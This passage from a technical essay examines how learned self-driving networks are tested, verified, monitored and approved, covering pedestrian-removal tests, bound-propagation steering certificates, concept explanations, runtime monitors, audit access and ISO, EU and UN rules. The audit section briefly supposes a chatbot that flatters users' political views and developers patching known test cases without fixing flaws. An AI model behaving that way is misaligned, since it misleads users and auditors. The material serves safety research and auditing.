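A model could have a low collision rate because it plans to travel only a short distance. On nuScenes frames, DiffusionDrive planned to cover about half the distance the human drove. At 8 metres per second, its plans hit the pedestrian in 7.6% of cases when the image showed the pedestrian and 9.2% when it did not. AutoVLA planned to travel about as far as the human drove, and its rates were 32.1% and 29.8%. A tester who compared only collisions would prefer DiffusionDrive, but its advantage might disappear if a developer retrained it to drive at a normal pace.

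The lighting change moved all six policies' plans further than the pedestrian did. On the nuScenes frames, average F was between 0.23 and 0.47 times average I. Three of the policies planned to drive faster in the dark, DiffusionDrive by 37%. Darkness is somewhat relevant to driving, and an independent detector lost the pedestrian in about a tenth of the darkened images, but neither fact justifies driving faster.

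The test was open loop, so each policy made one plan from one recorded moment. In a moving car, the policy would plan again a fraction of a second later and might brake then. *Does Visual Information Play a Decisive Role in Vision-Language-Action Model Driving Behavior?* (2026) describes a closed-loop simulation in which a driving model slowed for a stationary car when it had camera input and drove on when it had none. This single example shows that images can affect braking in a closed loop.

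The edits were imperfect too. The detector still found a pedestrian in 8.5% of the images edited to remove one, which could make F too small. Generated patches on empty road changed the plans 5% to 17% as much as removing a pedestrian did, which could make F too large. Neither error is big enough to explain why avoidance was so rare. The added speeds are a more serious concern, because they may not match the rest of the input, such as earlier images from a stationary car. At the recorded speeds alone, one case in 53 (also 1.9%) showed avoidance, but a sample that small is compatible with a true rate of up to about 10%.

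Some policies were also tested outside their training domain. SimLingo had learned to drive in a simulator but was tested on real images, which may partly explain why it moved towards the pedestrian in 32 cases and away in 13. It was the only policy outside its training domain in the Singapore scenes, but four of the six policies were outside theirs on the nuScenes frames.

### An input-editing test for the lane follower

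Yang and colleagues changed only the policies' inputs and recorded only the resulting plans, so black-box testing can expose some wrong reasons if someone thinks of the right edit. Bojarski and colleagues had earlier run a similar test on PilotNet with 200 images, using the network's internal activity to choose regions of each image. Shifting only those regions sideways changed the steering almost as much as shifting the whole image, while shifting the background had much less effect. A black-box tester would have to guess which regions to shift.

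Suppose a tester suspects that the lane follower steers by the kerb. The tester needs images that show both the lane lines and the kerb, and edits that move one without the other. The table shows made-up steering responses to shifts of 0.4 metres to the right for networks A and B, and for a third network, C, that uses both cues.

| What shifts | Correct response | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
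| Lines and kerb | Steer right | 0.8° | 0.8° | 0.8° |
| Lines only | Steer right | 0.8° | 0° | 0.5° |
| Kerb only | No change | 0° | 0.8° | 0.3° |
| A hedge well beyond the kerb | No change | 0° | 0° | 0° |

The responses also give a rough prediction for the bus bay. If network C's car moves y metres to the right of the lane centre, the lines pull it back while the kerb, now three metres further out, pulls it on. The car settles where the two pulls are equal:

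0.5 × y = 0.3 × (3 − y), so y = 1.1 metres

This is more than the 0.668 metres available, so the car would leave its lane. By the same calculation, the car would stay in its lane beside a bay this deep only if the kerb supplied at most 22% of the combined response. The prediction depends on the response growing in proportion to the shift, which may not hold over three metres, and on the bay being long enough for the car to settle.

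The tester could then proceed as follows:

1. Write down the correct response to each edit before running the network, so that the results can't influence the pass mark.
2. Make the edits. In a simulator, the tester can move the kerb in the scene itself, which also keeps the shadows consistent. Real photographs need an image editor.
3. Check every edited image. For *SparseWAM* (2026), two people checked that each edit was complete, that the road, the other road users and the viewpoint had not changed, and that the image looked real.
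4. Run the network on each version with all other inputs fixed. *Mechanistic Interpretability for End-to-End Self-Driving* (2026) follows this procedure, swapping in the edited front image and leaving the car's past states and intended route as they were. If the lane follower also receives past frames, they need the same edit.
5. Compare the signed steering changes, averaged over a stretch of road.
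6. Let the network drive a simulated road with a bus bay and a place where the kerb ends, to see whether the car actually leaves its lane.

A masking test needs a control, such as masking an irrelevant object. Oh and Lee (2026), in *Teaching VLMs What to Say, Not How to Reason*, masked objects in videos of traffic just before an accident and recorded whether models that process images and text changed their decision to stop, slow down or continue. One model changed its decision in 45.7% of cases when they masked the object that caused the accident, 45.7% when they masked an irrelevant object and 45.8% when they masked background. People changed their decisions mostly when the cause was masked. Without the other two figures, the model's first figure could be mistaken for evidence that it was attending to the hazard.

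If a model's outputs vary by chance, the tester should also run the unedited image twice. *Visual Grounding in Zero-Shot Vision-Language Control* (2026) does this to measure how much the output changes without an edit. It also tries blank images, random noise and frames from other scenes to check whether the model uses the image at all, which the tester needs to know before checking which part of it matters.

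A positive result is stronger evidence than a negative one. If the steering angle changes when only the kerb moves, and not when the hedge does, the steering depends on the kerb in those images. If the angle doesn't change, the tester has ruled out the kerb in those images, but not the grass verge, a seam in the asphalt or the car in front. The network may still use the kerb when the lines are faint, so the tester would also have to move the kerb in images with faded lines. Ten possible cues give 1,023 combinations that the network might use, and it may also use cues that nobody has thought of. Pomerleau looked for his network's reliance on grass after the Humvee had swerved at the bridge.

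An unchanged output can also have two explanations. If a plan stays the same when a pedestrian disappears, the network may have failed to detect the pedestrian, or it may have detected them without using the information. *Perceives but Doesn't Brake* (2026) points out that earlier shortcut tests don't distinguish between these. A developer would need to improve perception in the first case and the link from perception to planning in the second. Telling the two cases apart requires access to the network's internal signals.

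## What access to weights and internal signals adds

A tester who has a lane-following network's weights can calculate how far its steering could move over a range of images, instead of running the network on one image at a time. In September 2026, Ghalan and colleagues did this for the small networks behind the steering tolerance of 0.84 degrees. They used bound propagation, which follows a range of inputs through a network's layers and calculates a range that must contain the output.

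### Proving a limit on the steering

Most work of this kind lets every pixel vary a little around a real image. A range wide enough to include a night-time image would also include countless images that no camera could take, so a limit on it would reveal little about driving. Ghalan and colleagues instead had the simulator render a clear image and a foggy one from exactly the same position, then blended the two:

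x(s) = x_clear + s × (x_fog − x_clear)

The strength s runs from 0 for the clear image to 1 for full fog. A pixel with a brightness of 0.2 in the clear image and 0.6 in the foggy one has a brightness of 0.3 at s = 0.25. The whole range of images depends on this one number, and the calculation follows it through the network:

1. The first layer adds up pixels, each multiplied by a weight. Every pixel changes in a straight line as s rises, so every sum does too.
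2. Each sum goes through a unit that keeps positive values and turns negative ones into zero. If the sum changes sign within the range, the unit's output has a kink there. The method encloses that output between two straight lines, one never above it and one never below it.
3. The next layer adds up these outputs, and the method adds up the lines. For an upper limit, it takes the upper line where the weight is positive and the lower line where the weight is negative.
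4. After the last layer, the steering lies between two straight lines in s. Their highest and lowest points are the limits.

A made-up network with two units shows why the result can be too wide. The sums are 4s − 1 for unit 1 and 3s for unit 2, and the change in steering, in degrees, is unit 1's output minus unit 2's.

| Strength s | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Change in steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (clear) | 0 | 0 | 0° |
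| 0.25 | 0 | 0.75 | −0.75° |
| 1 (full fog) | 3 | 3 | 0° |

The steering changes most at quarter strength and not at all in full fog. Bound propagation encloses the output of unit 1 between the lines 4s − 1 and 3s. Subtracting unit 2 puts the change in steering between s − 1 and 0, so it cannot go below −1 degree. The range is too wide, since the true minimum is −0.75 degrees, but it can't be too narrow, because unit 1's output always stays between the two lines.

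With a tolerance of 0.84 degrees, a limit of 1 degree would make the tester reject a network that is within tolerance. Cutting the range at s = 0.25 solves this because unit 1 follows a straight line on each side of the cut, so the limit becomes exactly −0.75. Ghalan and colleagues cut each range into 16 pieces. With only four, one limit was 1.07 times the tolerance.

They repeated the calculation at 133 positions along the arterial road, about 14 metres apart. At each position they measured how far the fog could move a network's steering from its steering on the clear image. They then averaged these changes over the lap, because the tolerance applies to a sustained error. The fog's strength could differ between positions, but each position contributes separately to the average, so the worst average is the average of the worst values. This avoids searching through combinations of strengths,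 of which there would be 10¹³³ even with only ten strengths at each position. The calculation for each network and condition takes 133 × 16 = 2,128 small calculations, or a few minutes on one graphics processor.

### What the calculation found

A network received a certificate for a condition if its worst average steering change stayed within the tolerance. The certificate is not an approval of the car for road use. The table shows five results from the arterial road, with the average steering change given as a multiple of the tolerance.

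| Network and condition | At full strength | Worst case found | Driven at full strength | Certificate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear-trained, fog | 0.69 | 1.01, at s = 0.41 | Left its lane | Refused |
| Clear-trained, low sun | 0.37 | 1.87, at s = 0.60 | Left its lane | Refused |
| Mixed-trained, fog | Within tolerance | 1.18, with varying strength | Stayed in lane | Refused |
| Mixed-trained, night | Within tolerance | 1.21, with varying strength | Stayed in lane | Refused |
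| Mixed-trained, low sun | Within tolerance | Within tolerance | Stayed in lane | Granted |

The clear-trained network's steering peaks at an intermediate strength of both fog and low sun, and the peak is much higher in low sun. The mixed-trained network, which learned from all four conditions, drove cleanly in fog and at night but did not receive a certificate for either.

The simulator result and the refused certificate are both right about the mixed-trained network because they apply to different kinds of fog. The simulator spreads fog evenly along the road, and no strength of even fog pushed the average steering change beyond the tolerance. The certificate would also have covered fog that changes from one position to the next. Ghalan and colleagues found a pattern of strengths for which the network's own steering exceeds the tolerance, so the refusal does not come from limits that were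 too wide. Real fog is patchy, but the worst pattern can jump between thin and thick every 14 metres, with every jump pushing the steering to the same side. Restricting how quickly the strength may change would make the verdict more useful.

Over both roads, the certificates and the driving results agreed in 10 of the 12 cases where the calculation could have gone either way. In the other two, fog and night, certificates were refused although the cars stayed in their lanes. No car left its lane in a condition for which its network had a certificate. That is a good record for a small study, but the method has a gap. The clear-trained network left its lane with conditions at full strength, where the calculated averages were within the tolerance. If its steering had not happened to be worse at intermediate strengths, it would have received certificates for conditions in which it could not drive.

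Part of the gap may come from measuring changes against the network's own clear-weather steering. This leaves out the network's ordinary errors, which already took the car up to 0.42 metres from the lane centre. Averaging over a whole lap is another likely cause, because a strong pull to the left in one bend and to the right in another cancel out, although either could take the car out of its lane. The limit on the average is proven, but the step from that average to staying in the lane rests on the 12 comparisons.

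The certificates also don't rank conditions by how well the car drives. The mixed-trained network received one for low sun, where the car used almost all of its margin, but not for night, where it had the most margin left.

A tester without the weights could have found the same peaks by running the network at 100 strengths for each of the 133 positions, only 13,300 images in total, and picking the worst strength at each position. But this search could miss a narrow peak between two of the strengths tried, which the weights make it possible to rule out.

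The proof also covers only small networks, which Ghalan and colleagues trained to imitate a larger one similar to PilotNet. Even the largest had only three convolutional layers, and adding layers widened the bounds by a factor of 2.3 to 3.7 for the same number of units. All the images came from one simulator, which rendered only the two ends of each blend. Real fog hides distant objects more than near ones, so fog at half strength differs from an even mix of a clear and a foggy image. This difference could matter a great deal, because the network reacted far more strongly to images made with a standard physical formula for fog, even though they resembled the simulator's fog reasonably well. The team also had to leave out rain, which the simulator draws partly at random.

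The verdicts also depend on the fitted time of 1.85 seconds. Shortening it by about a hundredth of a second would lower the fog peak of 1.01 to the limit, but the low-sun peak of 1.87 would stay above the limit even if the time were shortened much more.

### Counting active neurons

Testers can use internal signals to evaluate a set of tests rather than the network. One such measure, neuron coverage, is the share of a network's units that at least one test input activates. Toohey, Raunak and Binkley (2021), in *From Neuron Coverage to Steering Angle*, compare it to statement coverage in ordinary software, which counts the lines of code that tests run. They describe the value of neuron coverage for finding failures as a hypothesis.

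The comparison with statement coverage is weak. Low statement coverage is a useful warning because a test can't reveal a fault in a line of code it never runs. In a neural network, the fault usually lies in how units combine, and each unit may be active in some test that doesn't expose the fault. In the two-unit example, a single image in full fog activates both units and gives 100% coverage, but the steering on that image is correct and the error at quarter strength remains undiscovered. Ordinary street images could likewise activate every unit of a network that steers by the kerb without revealing the problem. High coverage therefore can't show that testing is complete, although a tester might still use unactivated units as hints about which images to try next.

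### Explaining the steering

Internal signals can help explain why a plan stays the same when a tester removes a pedestrian from the image. The tester trains a small classifier, called a probe, to predict from one layer's activity whether a pedestrian is present. If the probe works on new images, the information reached that layer, but the later layers did not change the plan in response. If no probe works, perception probably missed the pedestrian. To show that the network uses the information, the tester has to change the signal and record what happens to the plan, because a probe can succeed on information the network ignores.

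Heat maps, which highlight the pixels that most influenced an output, are easier to produce but also easier to misread. Motzkus and Bernhard (2026) give several reasons in *Driving the Wrong Way*. A unit may respond to the light or the weather, which has no particular place in the image, or to the car's speed, which is not in the image at all. In GTRS, a planner they studied, the image-processing layers themselves produced strong highlights in the middle of the image that could hide the real signal. Even an accurate heat map shows only which pixels mattered, not what the network computed from them.

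Motzkus and Bernhard therefore looked for concepts inside the planner GTRS, which scores a set of candidate paths and follows the best one. They trained an autoencoder on the internal numbers from which GTRS calculates these scores, allowing only 64 of its 256 units to be active at a time. This encourages each unit to represent one recognisable thing, such as a car ahead or yellow markings at a left turn. The units for a car ahead also affected the planner's score for obeying traffic lights. This is probably a shortcut, since cars often stop in front of lights.

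Motzkus and Bernhard then switched off three units that strongly affected several scores. The planner's overall score on a NAVSIM benchmark rose from 0.496 to 0.593, compared with 0.524 for the original planner without the autoencoder. Its score for staying on the drivable area rose from 0.75 to 0.88, while its progress score fell from 0.64 to 0.54. Switching units off is better evidence than a heat map because it shows what the planner does without them. But they don't report what the three units stand for, so it's unclear why the planner drives more cautiously without them. They call fully understanding such concepts a largely open research problem.

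### Explanations built into the planner

In *Explainable deep learning improves human mental models of self-driving cars*, Kenny, Dharmavaram and colleagues (2026) modified a planner in work from the robotaxi developer Motional and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). The planner receives a list of objects from perception and scores 146 candidate paths by how closely each resembles human driving. They replaced the final scoring step with two steps. The first turns the planner's internal numbers into values for eight or ten named concepts, such as "approaching stopped vehicle" or "close to cyclist". The second calculates the score from those values alone. Driving performance changed by less than 1%.

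Because the scores depend on nothing else, Kenny and colleagues call the explanations causally faithful. On a private track, the car kept stopping beside a traffic cone, and the safety driver assumed the cone was the cause. The display showed a high value for "approaching stopped vehicle", although no vehicle was there. When the team removed the cone, the car still stopped in the same place, and the concept value followed a similar pattern. A black-box tester could also have removed the cone, but would have had no signal suggesting what to investigate next.

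The display is faithful only to the last step. It correctly shows that the planner chose to stop because that concept's value was high, but it does not explain why the earlier layers, which remain opaque, produced a high value on an empty road.

The names are also unreliable. On data kept out of training, the reported concepts were correct only 23% of the time on average, although MIT News' *System helps humans predict when self-driving cars will make mistakes* calls the explanations accurate. The F1 score, which combines this figure with the share of real cases detected, was 0.31 out of 1, and for cyclists it was close to zero. Ten labels that are so often wrong could hardly be enough to choose among 146 paths as well as the original planner does, so the values probably carry information that their names don't describe.

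One of the three track examples used a different design, in which the concept classifier ran beside the original scoring step and had no part in the decision. When the car stopped near parked vehicles, the display pointed to "close to another vehicle", and the car moved again after the driver took it further away. Kenny and colleagues acknowledge that this design may be less faithful.

In the cyclist tests, the car always stopped safely, but the value for "close to cyclist" stayed below 1%. The team later found that the planner was not set up to receive information about cyclists and had chosen paths that would have hit them. A separate emergency system had braked. Motional engineer Momchil Tomov writes in a company article, *Inside the Brain of a Self-Driving Car* (2026), that if the car brakes, a concept triggered it, but that was not true in these tests. The concept display gave the driver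 a reason to be careful, which the car's behaviour had not. However, a tester could have found the fault without concepts by recording the planner's paths before the emergency system intervened.

After seeing the explanations, 27 of 30 members of the public and eight of nine Motional staff better understood why the car had behaved as it did. This is evidence that the display is useful to drivers, but not that it describes the whole computation. To build the same kind of explanation into a lane follower, engineers would have to choose and label the concepts in advance. If nobody thought of "distance to the kerb", its influence would be hidden inside some other concept's value.

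### Watching the car while it drives

A runtime monitor runs alongside a driving system and warns of trouble before it happens. It can work from outputs alone. In *Arguing Machines*, Fridman, Ding and colleagues (2017) compared the steering of Tesla's Autopilot with that of a PilotNet-like network they had trained on 420 hours of Autopilot driving. If the two disagreed enough over one second, the monitor predicted that Autopilot would disengage or the driver would take over within the next five seconds. It was right 90.4% of the time.

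That figure comes from a sample split equally between ordinary driving and moments around a disengagement, but in the recordings a disengagement occurred only about once every four minutes. If the monitor's error rate is the same for both kinds of moment, about one warning in five would be followed by a disengagement. The second network had also learned from Autopilot's steering, which makes the two more likely to make the same mistakes.

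The monitor in *EvoEye* (Cheng, Briand and Xie, 2026) instead reads internal signals passed between the parts of Baidu's Apollo: the detected objects, their predicted movements, the planned path and the control commands. It uses the last ten frames to estimate the risk of a collision within three seconds. The paper compares it in simulation with SelfOracle, which looks only for unusual camera images, and with two simple rules based on the positions and speeds that perception reports. The table shows the share of dangerous frames each monitor caught when set to raise false alarms on about 5% of safe frames.

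| Monitor | Signals used | Highway | Intersection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to collision | Detected objects | 23.1% | 21.6% |
| Safe-distance rules | Detected objects | 31.8% | 26.9% |
| SelfOracle | Camera images | 30.6% | 52.5% |
| EvoEye's monitor | Messages from four modules | 47.0% | 76.3% |

EvoEye's monitor also warned earlier. When Cheng and colleagues required three warnings in a row, it gave an average of 2.3 seconds' notice on the highway, compared with 1.1 for SelfOracle. But when a single warning was enough, SelfOracle caught 97.3% of the highway collisions and EvoEye's monitor caught 81.3%. Retraining the monitor on simulated scenes it had misjudged helped on the highway but made little difference at the intersection.

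The comparison with SelfOracle does not isolate the value of internal access, because EvoEye's monitor learned from labelled collisions while SelfOracle learned what normal images look like. A better test compares EvoEye's full monitor with a version that received only control commands, Apollo's final output. The full monitor's F1 score was 0.28 on the highway and 0.65 at the intersection, compared with 0.12 and 0.51 for the version with only control commands. A version that received only detected objects scored 0.26 and 0.63, so most of the benefit came from knowing what Apollo had detected around the car.

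Even the full monitor is far from ready to control the brakes, since about four in five of the frames it flagged on the highway were false alarms. A network like PilotNet has no such messages, so a monitor for the lane follower would have to work from the raw activity of its layers.

### How much access an auditor needs

Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024) argue in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that querying an AI system is not enough to audit it rigorously. An outside auditor can try only a tiny share of possible inputs and has to guess which ones matter. A developer who knows the tests can correct the outputs on those cases without fixing the underlying flaw. A failed test also gives little help in finding the cause.

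Weights make the search for failures much more efficient. A black-box tester who wants to know how PilotNet's steering responds to each of its 39,600 input values has to change them one at a time, which takes 39,600 extra runs for a single image. With the weights, one backward calculation through the network gives all the responses. Casper and colleagues point out that many black-box attacks either estimate the same quantities slowly or were developed on an open model and then tried on a closed one.

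Internal access can also provide evidence that a network does not use some piece of information. Casper and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that might flatter its users' political views. If no classifier can predict from the chatbot's internal signals whether a user is liberal or conservative, the chatbot is unlikely to adapt its answers to the user's politics. A tester could apply the same reasoning to the lane follower by moving the kerb while keeping the lines fixed. If no probe can recover the kerb's position from the last layers, the steering is unlikely to depend on it. With outputs alone, the tester can show only that the kerb made no difference in the images tried.

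Casper and colleagues also call for outside-the-box access, meaning access to the training data, code, documentation and results of internal tests. This might be their most useful request for the lane follower. A list of the training roads would show that they all came from one town with identical kerbs, so the auditor would know what to test even before examining the network's internals.

Google told the European Union in 2021 that there would always be better ways to verify an AI system's performance than access to its source code, such as testing inputs and outputs, according to Casper and colleagues, who call the claim unsubstantiated. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that every audit should include at least black-box access, which works for any kind of system and carries less risk than stronger access, but it leaves open when auditors need more. It adds that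 black-box results are sure to match how the system behaves in practice. For a driving network, this is true of the steering angle it outputs for a given image, but not of how the car drives.

Secrecy is the easier objection to answer. Casper and colleagues propose letting auditors run analyses on the developer's servers without copying the weights, or work in a secure room on site. They compare this with the International Atomic Energy Agency, which employs more than 300 inspectors to visit nuclear facilities, and with financial auditors, who handle confidential records under contract and law. They concede that remote access is hard to design well, because some combinations of internal signals would let an auditor reconstruct the weights.

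The effort required depends on the analysis. Ghalan and colleagues needed only minutes of computing for each certificate, but they first had to build networks small enough to verify and render matching images of every position. On-site inspections need specialist staff, and much of the work would have to be repeated after each retraining.

A network may be impossible to understand even with access to its weights and internal signals. Casper and colleagues acknowledge that thorough analysis of a network's internal workings has so far succeeded mainly on simple tasks, and that extending it to large models is an open problem. Bound propagation avoids this problem because it can calculate the range of values a unit can take without anyone knowing what the unit represents. But the largest network that Ghalan and colleagues verified had about 100,000 units, while Alpamayo 2 Super has 34 billion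 parameters.

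## What safety cases, approval and crash investigation can do with a black box

In conventional safety analysis, engineers examine a system part by part, so they don't have to understand all of it at once. In failure mode and effects analysis, a widely used method, they list the parts and the ways each can fail, trace each failure's effect on the vehicle, and look for its cause. They then remove the causes they can and set requirements for the parts to control the remaining risk.

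### Listing the ways a lane follower can fail

The method suits a lane-keeping system in which one program finds the lane lines and another calculates the steering angle. The table shows part of a made-up analysis.

| Part | Failure | Cause | Effect on the car | Requirement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera | Image freezes | Loose connector | Steers for a stretch of road it has already passed | Detect a repeated image within 0.2 seconds |
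| Lane detector | Takes a seam in the asphalt for a line | Rule accepts any long, bright edge | Drives off centre | Reject lines that are not a lane's width apart |
| Controller | Corrects too strongly | Setting meant for a lower speed | Weaves | Correct less as speed rises |
| Steering motor | Sticks | Worn gear | Cannot follow a bend | Provide a second motor |

Suppose the engineers accept one lane departure per 100,000 hours of driving. They can divide this allowance among the system's parts. If the lane detector gets 40% of it, or one departure per 250,000 hours, a separate team can test the detector against images on which people have marked the lines.

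With a network like PilotNet, the rows for the camera and the motor stay the same, but a single row for the network replaces those for the lane detector and the controller. Its failure is "wrong angle", and the effect is that the car may leave its lane. The engineers have nothing to write under "cause", because a wrong angle comes from about 250,000 weights acting together and not from a faulty rule that someone could correct. They also can't divide the network's share of the allowance among its layers, because no designer decided what each layer should output.

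Developers can classify steering errors by type. A steady pull to one side, rapid jitter and a late command affect the car differently, so each can have its own limit, such as the 0.84-degree tolerance for a steady error at 20 miles per hour. But classifying an error doesn't identify its cause. A developer who learns that the network pulls to the left still doesn't know whether the kerb, the sun or a worn line is responsible.

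Capping the steering angle doesn't solve the problem. On a road whose sharpest bends have a radius of 200 metres, the car in the tolerance calculation has to turn its front wheels by up to 0.86 degrees. A cap that allows this also allows a steady error of 0.84 degrees, the full tolerance, on a straight road.

### Retraining produces a new function

A network has no faulty rule to correct, so engineers usually repair it by adding training examples and retraining it. The retrained network is a new function, f′, which may return a different angle from the old function, f, for any image, including images unrelated to the fault.

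Suppose the old and new versions each fail 10 of 1,000 test scenes, but only two of those scenes are the same. The pass rate is still 99%, yet the new version fails eight scenes that the old one passed. The table shows how an update affects each kind of evidence.

| Evidence | After retraining |
|---|---|
| List of hazards, lane width, steering tolerance | Still valid, because it depends on the car and the road |
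| Test scenes and reference answers | Still usable, unless engineers trained the new version on them |
| Error rates and distance driven without a departure | Lapse |
| Proven steering limits, error models, findings from internal signals | Lapse |
| Comparison of simulated and real driving | Partly lapses, because networks differ in how they react to simulated images |
| Known failures | Worth testing again |

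Jackson, Richmond and colleagues point out in *Certified Control* (2021) that a good accident record stops being valid statistical evidence as soon as the code changes. In 2018 Tesla updated its cars' software about every six to eight weeks, according to the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) report *Collision Between a Sport Utility Vehicle Operating With Partial Driving Automation* (2020). On a strict reading, a fleet would have to drive the whole distance needed to show a low fatality rate before the next update.

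A developer can recover some of the lost evidence by running both versions on images from the old drives. If the steering angles barely differ, the old record gives some support to the new version on those roads. But the comparison is open-loop, so the new version still needs closed-loop tests.

### What the standards ask for

ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, is one of the four documents that matter most for a learned driving module. It is a "publicly available specification", which ISO can issue before it has agreed on a full standard.

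| Document | What it covers | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262 | Hazards from malfunctioning electrical and electronic systems | A rating of each hazard by severity, exposure and how well people can control it, with requirements and evidence to match |
| ISO 21448, or SOTIF | Hazards from systems that work as built but are not good enough for the situation | A search for conditions that trigger hazardous behaviour, until the remaining risk is acceptable |
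| ISO/PAS 8800 | AI components in road vehicles | Safety requirements for the component and its data, an argument that it meets them, and monitoring in use |
| UL 4600 | Products that operate without human supervision, such as driverless cars | A safety case for the whole product, with independent assessment and measurements in service |

A memory error that changes one of the lane follower's weights is a malfunction under ISO 26262. If the network steers into a bus bay while computing exactly what its weights specify, there is no malfunction, and the hazard falls under ISO 21448.

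ISO 21448 suits a black box better because engineers using it look for causes in the surroundings instead of inside the network. In the process Borg and colleagues describe, engineers look for triggering conditions for each risk, such as low sun for the lane follower. If the car's response is unacceptable, they change the system or its requirements. They then test the known hazardous scenarios, look for unknown ones, and estimate how likely the car is to meet a hazardous scenario that nobody has found. They can list a bus bay as a triggering condition without knowing that the network steers by the kerb, but they have to think of bus bays or come across one in testing. The standard excludes deliberate attacks, so a billboard designed to steer cars off the road needs a separate security analysis.

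UL 4600 lists topics that the safety case has to address, and the developer has to justify the evidence for each. An assessor can therefore reject a weak argument, but the standard sets no minimum network accuracy or test distance to judge it against.

### Linking a network's errors to crashes

Salay and colleagues reviewed existing safety cases and found a gap between claims about the car and claims about its parts. One template gave the example claims that a vehicle averages at most 89 crashes per million miles and that its detector identifies traffic lights in 87% of the images that contain them. The template did not show how the detector's accuracy affects the crash rate.

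Their own template, ISCaP, makes the connection through "hazardous misperception patterns". A pattern combines a driving scenario with a sequence of perception errors that would cause a crash in it. For example, a car is waiting to turn left and fails to detect an oncoming vehicle for long enough to begin the turn. For each pattern, the developer sets upper limits on three probabilities and multiplies them:

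P(scenario) × P(error sequence, given the scenario) × P(crash, given both)

Suppose the car waits to turn left across traffic on one drive in 10, the detector misses the oncoming vehicle for long enough in one such turn in 100,000, and half of these errors end in a crash. This pattern then causes one crash in two million drives. The developer adds up the crash rates for all patterns, so the total is too low if a pattern hasn't been identified. ISCaP includes a claim that the patterns cover every hazardous misperception, which also needs evidence.

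The template is for perception components, and PilotNet doesn't report a lane position that could be wrong. A developer could instead apply the same reasoning to steering errors that last long enough to take the car out of its lane, and calculate their rate for each condition. The table does this with made-up numbers for a network retrained to handle low sun.

| Condition | Share of distance | Departures before | Departures after |
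|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 90% | 1 per 100,000 km | 1 per 10,000 km |
| Low sun | 8% | 1 per 1,000 km | 1 per 10,000 km |
| Fog | 2% | 1 per 2,000 km | 1 per 2,000 km |
| All driving | 100% | 1 per 10,100 km | 1 per 9,300 km |

Retraining has cut departures in low sun to a tenth of their previous rate, but the car is slightly worse overall because it has become worse in clear weather. If the developer retested only in low sun and kept the old figures for the other conditions, the calculation would give one departure per 37,000 kilometres, about four times better than the true figure.

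AMLAS, a method from the University of York, covers the development of the learned component itself. It has six stages:

1. Define the component's role and the scope of its safety case.
2. Turn the vehicle's safety requirements into requirements for the component.
3. Set requirements for the data, then collect and check the data.
4. Train the model and test it during development.
5. Verify it on data that had no influence on training.
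6. Install it in the vehicle and test the whole system.

The process produces 34 pieces of documentation and evidence. Borg and colleagues followed it for SMIRK, the pedestrian braking system, and found that even a component for such a simple operational design domain needed a large safety case.

The data stage offers the best chance of preventing the lane follower from learning the kerb shortcut. Engineers could require training roads where the distance between the line and the kerb varies, and an assessor could check this without seeing the weights. AMLAS gives engineers a place to write this requirement, but they first have to suspect that the module might steer by the kerb instead of the line.

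### An independent checker

A developer can also add a runtime monitor that blocks unsafe commands instead of only warning of trouble. According to Jackson and colleagues, such a monitor should be simple enough to verify, should intervene only when necessary, and should prevent accidents in a wide range of conditions. They argue that an ordinary monitor can't do all three. In snow, a simple lidar monitor either brakes for snowflakes or ignores so many reflections that it may miss a motorcycle. A monitor that can tell snowflakes from a motorcycle needs complicated perception software, which is as hard to verify as the system it checks.

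Certified Control, their alternative, relies on the fact that checking an answer is often easier than finding it. It works in three steps:

1. The main system, which may include neural networks, proposes an action such as driving on at the current speed.
2. It attaches a certificate with selected sensor readings that support the action. The sensors sign their readings digitally so that the main system can't fake them.
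3. The monitor checks whether the evidence is sufficient. If it isn't, the monitor blocks the action or replaces it with a safer one.

With lidar, the main system filters out the snow and selects points beyond it. Each point shows that the laser met nothing on the way there, so enough points spread across the path rule out any obstacle above a certain size. The monitor only has to check the points' spacing and distance. Jackson and colleagues tried the design on a model race car and formally verified the lidar check. Keeping the monitor small matters because proofs take so much work. Jackson and colleagues cite seL4, the core of an operating system, whose 10,000 lines of code needed about 200,000 lines of proof and 25 to 30 person-years.

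They also describe certificates for lane following but have not formally verified them. Such a certificate could contain a camera image and the supposed positions of the lane lines. PilotNet doesn't output lane lines, so the developer would need a separate lane detector to supply them. The evidence is also weaker than with lidar, because a lidar point is direct physical evidence of free space, while a white stripe in an image may be a lane line, an old marking or the edge of an exit.

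### Approval in Europe and at the United Nations

In Europe, an authority must approve a vehicle type before the manufacturer can sell it. *A Laboratory on the Road* (Eriksson, 2026) examines how EU Regulation 2022/1426, the first European approval framework for automated driving systems, deals with systems whose behaviour nobody can fully verify in a laboratory. The regulation limits each system to an operational design domain, tests the whole system's behaviour in scenarios rather than the mechanisms of its components, and continues to assess the system on public roads after approval. Eriksson concludes that approval never resolves the risks and that the public has become the subject of a continuing experiment.

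That description is fair, but longer tests before approval would not end the experiment, because no test fleet can drive far enough to measure the rate of very rare crashes. Protecting the public then depends on how quickly monitoring reveals a fault and whether the authority acts on it.

The United Nations regulation on automated driving systems takes a similar approach. A UN forum adopted the text on 24 June 2026, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). Manufacturers must present a safety case and have their safety management audited. According to UN News, they must also monitor vehicles in use, record safety-relevant data on board and show that their simulators are credible. The system must drive at least as well as a competent human.

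The regulation was not yet in force in early December 2026, although UN News had expected it to take effect in about a month. The formal notice from the United Nations (2026), dated 30 July, gives governments six months to object. The regulation will take effect at the end of January 2027 unless more than one-fifth of the parties to the underlying agreement object. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) describes a parallel UN proposal that also requires a safety case, along with virtual, track and road tests.

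### The dispute over Tesla's supervised system

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised) can steer on city streets and motorways, but a human driver must supervise it, so it is a driver-assistance system and the rules for automated driving systems don't apply. RDW, the Dutch vehicle authority, approved it for the Netherlands in April 2026. Other EU countries can accept that approval without repeating the tests, according to The Next Web's *Slovenia becomes the sixth EU country to clear Tesla’s FSD*. EU-wide approval needs the votes of 15 of the 27 member states (55%), representing 65% of the population.

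The system had no EU-wide approval as of early December. Prior (2026) counted 12 countries in favour in late November, after Italy's endorsement. On 1 December, the European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), a road safety group, wrote in its *Q&A* (2026) that the system had been renamed Tesla Assisted Driving and that a vote might take place on 15 December.

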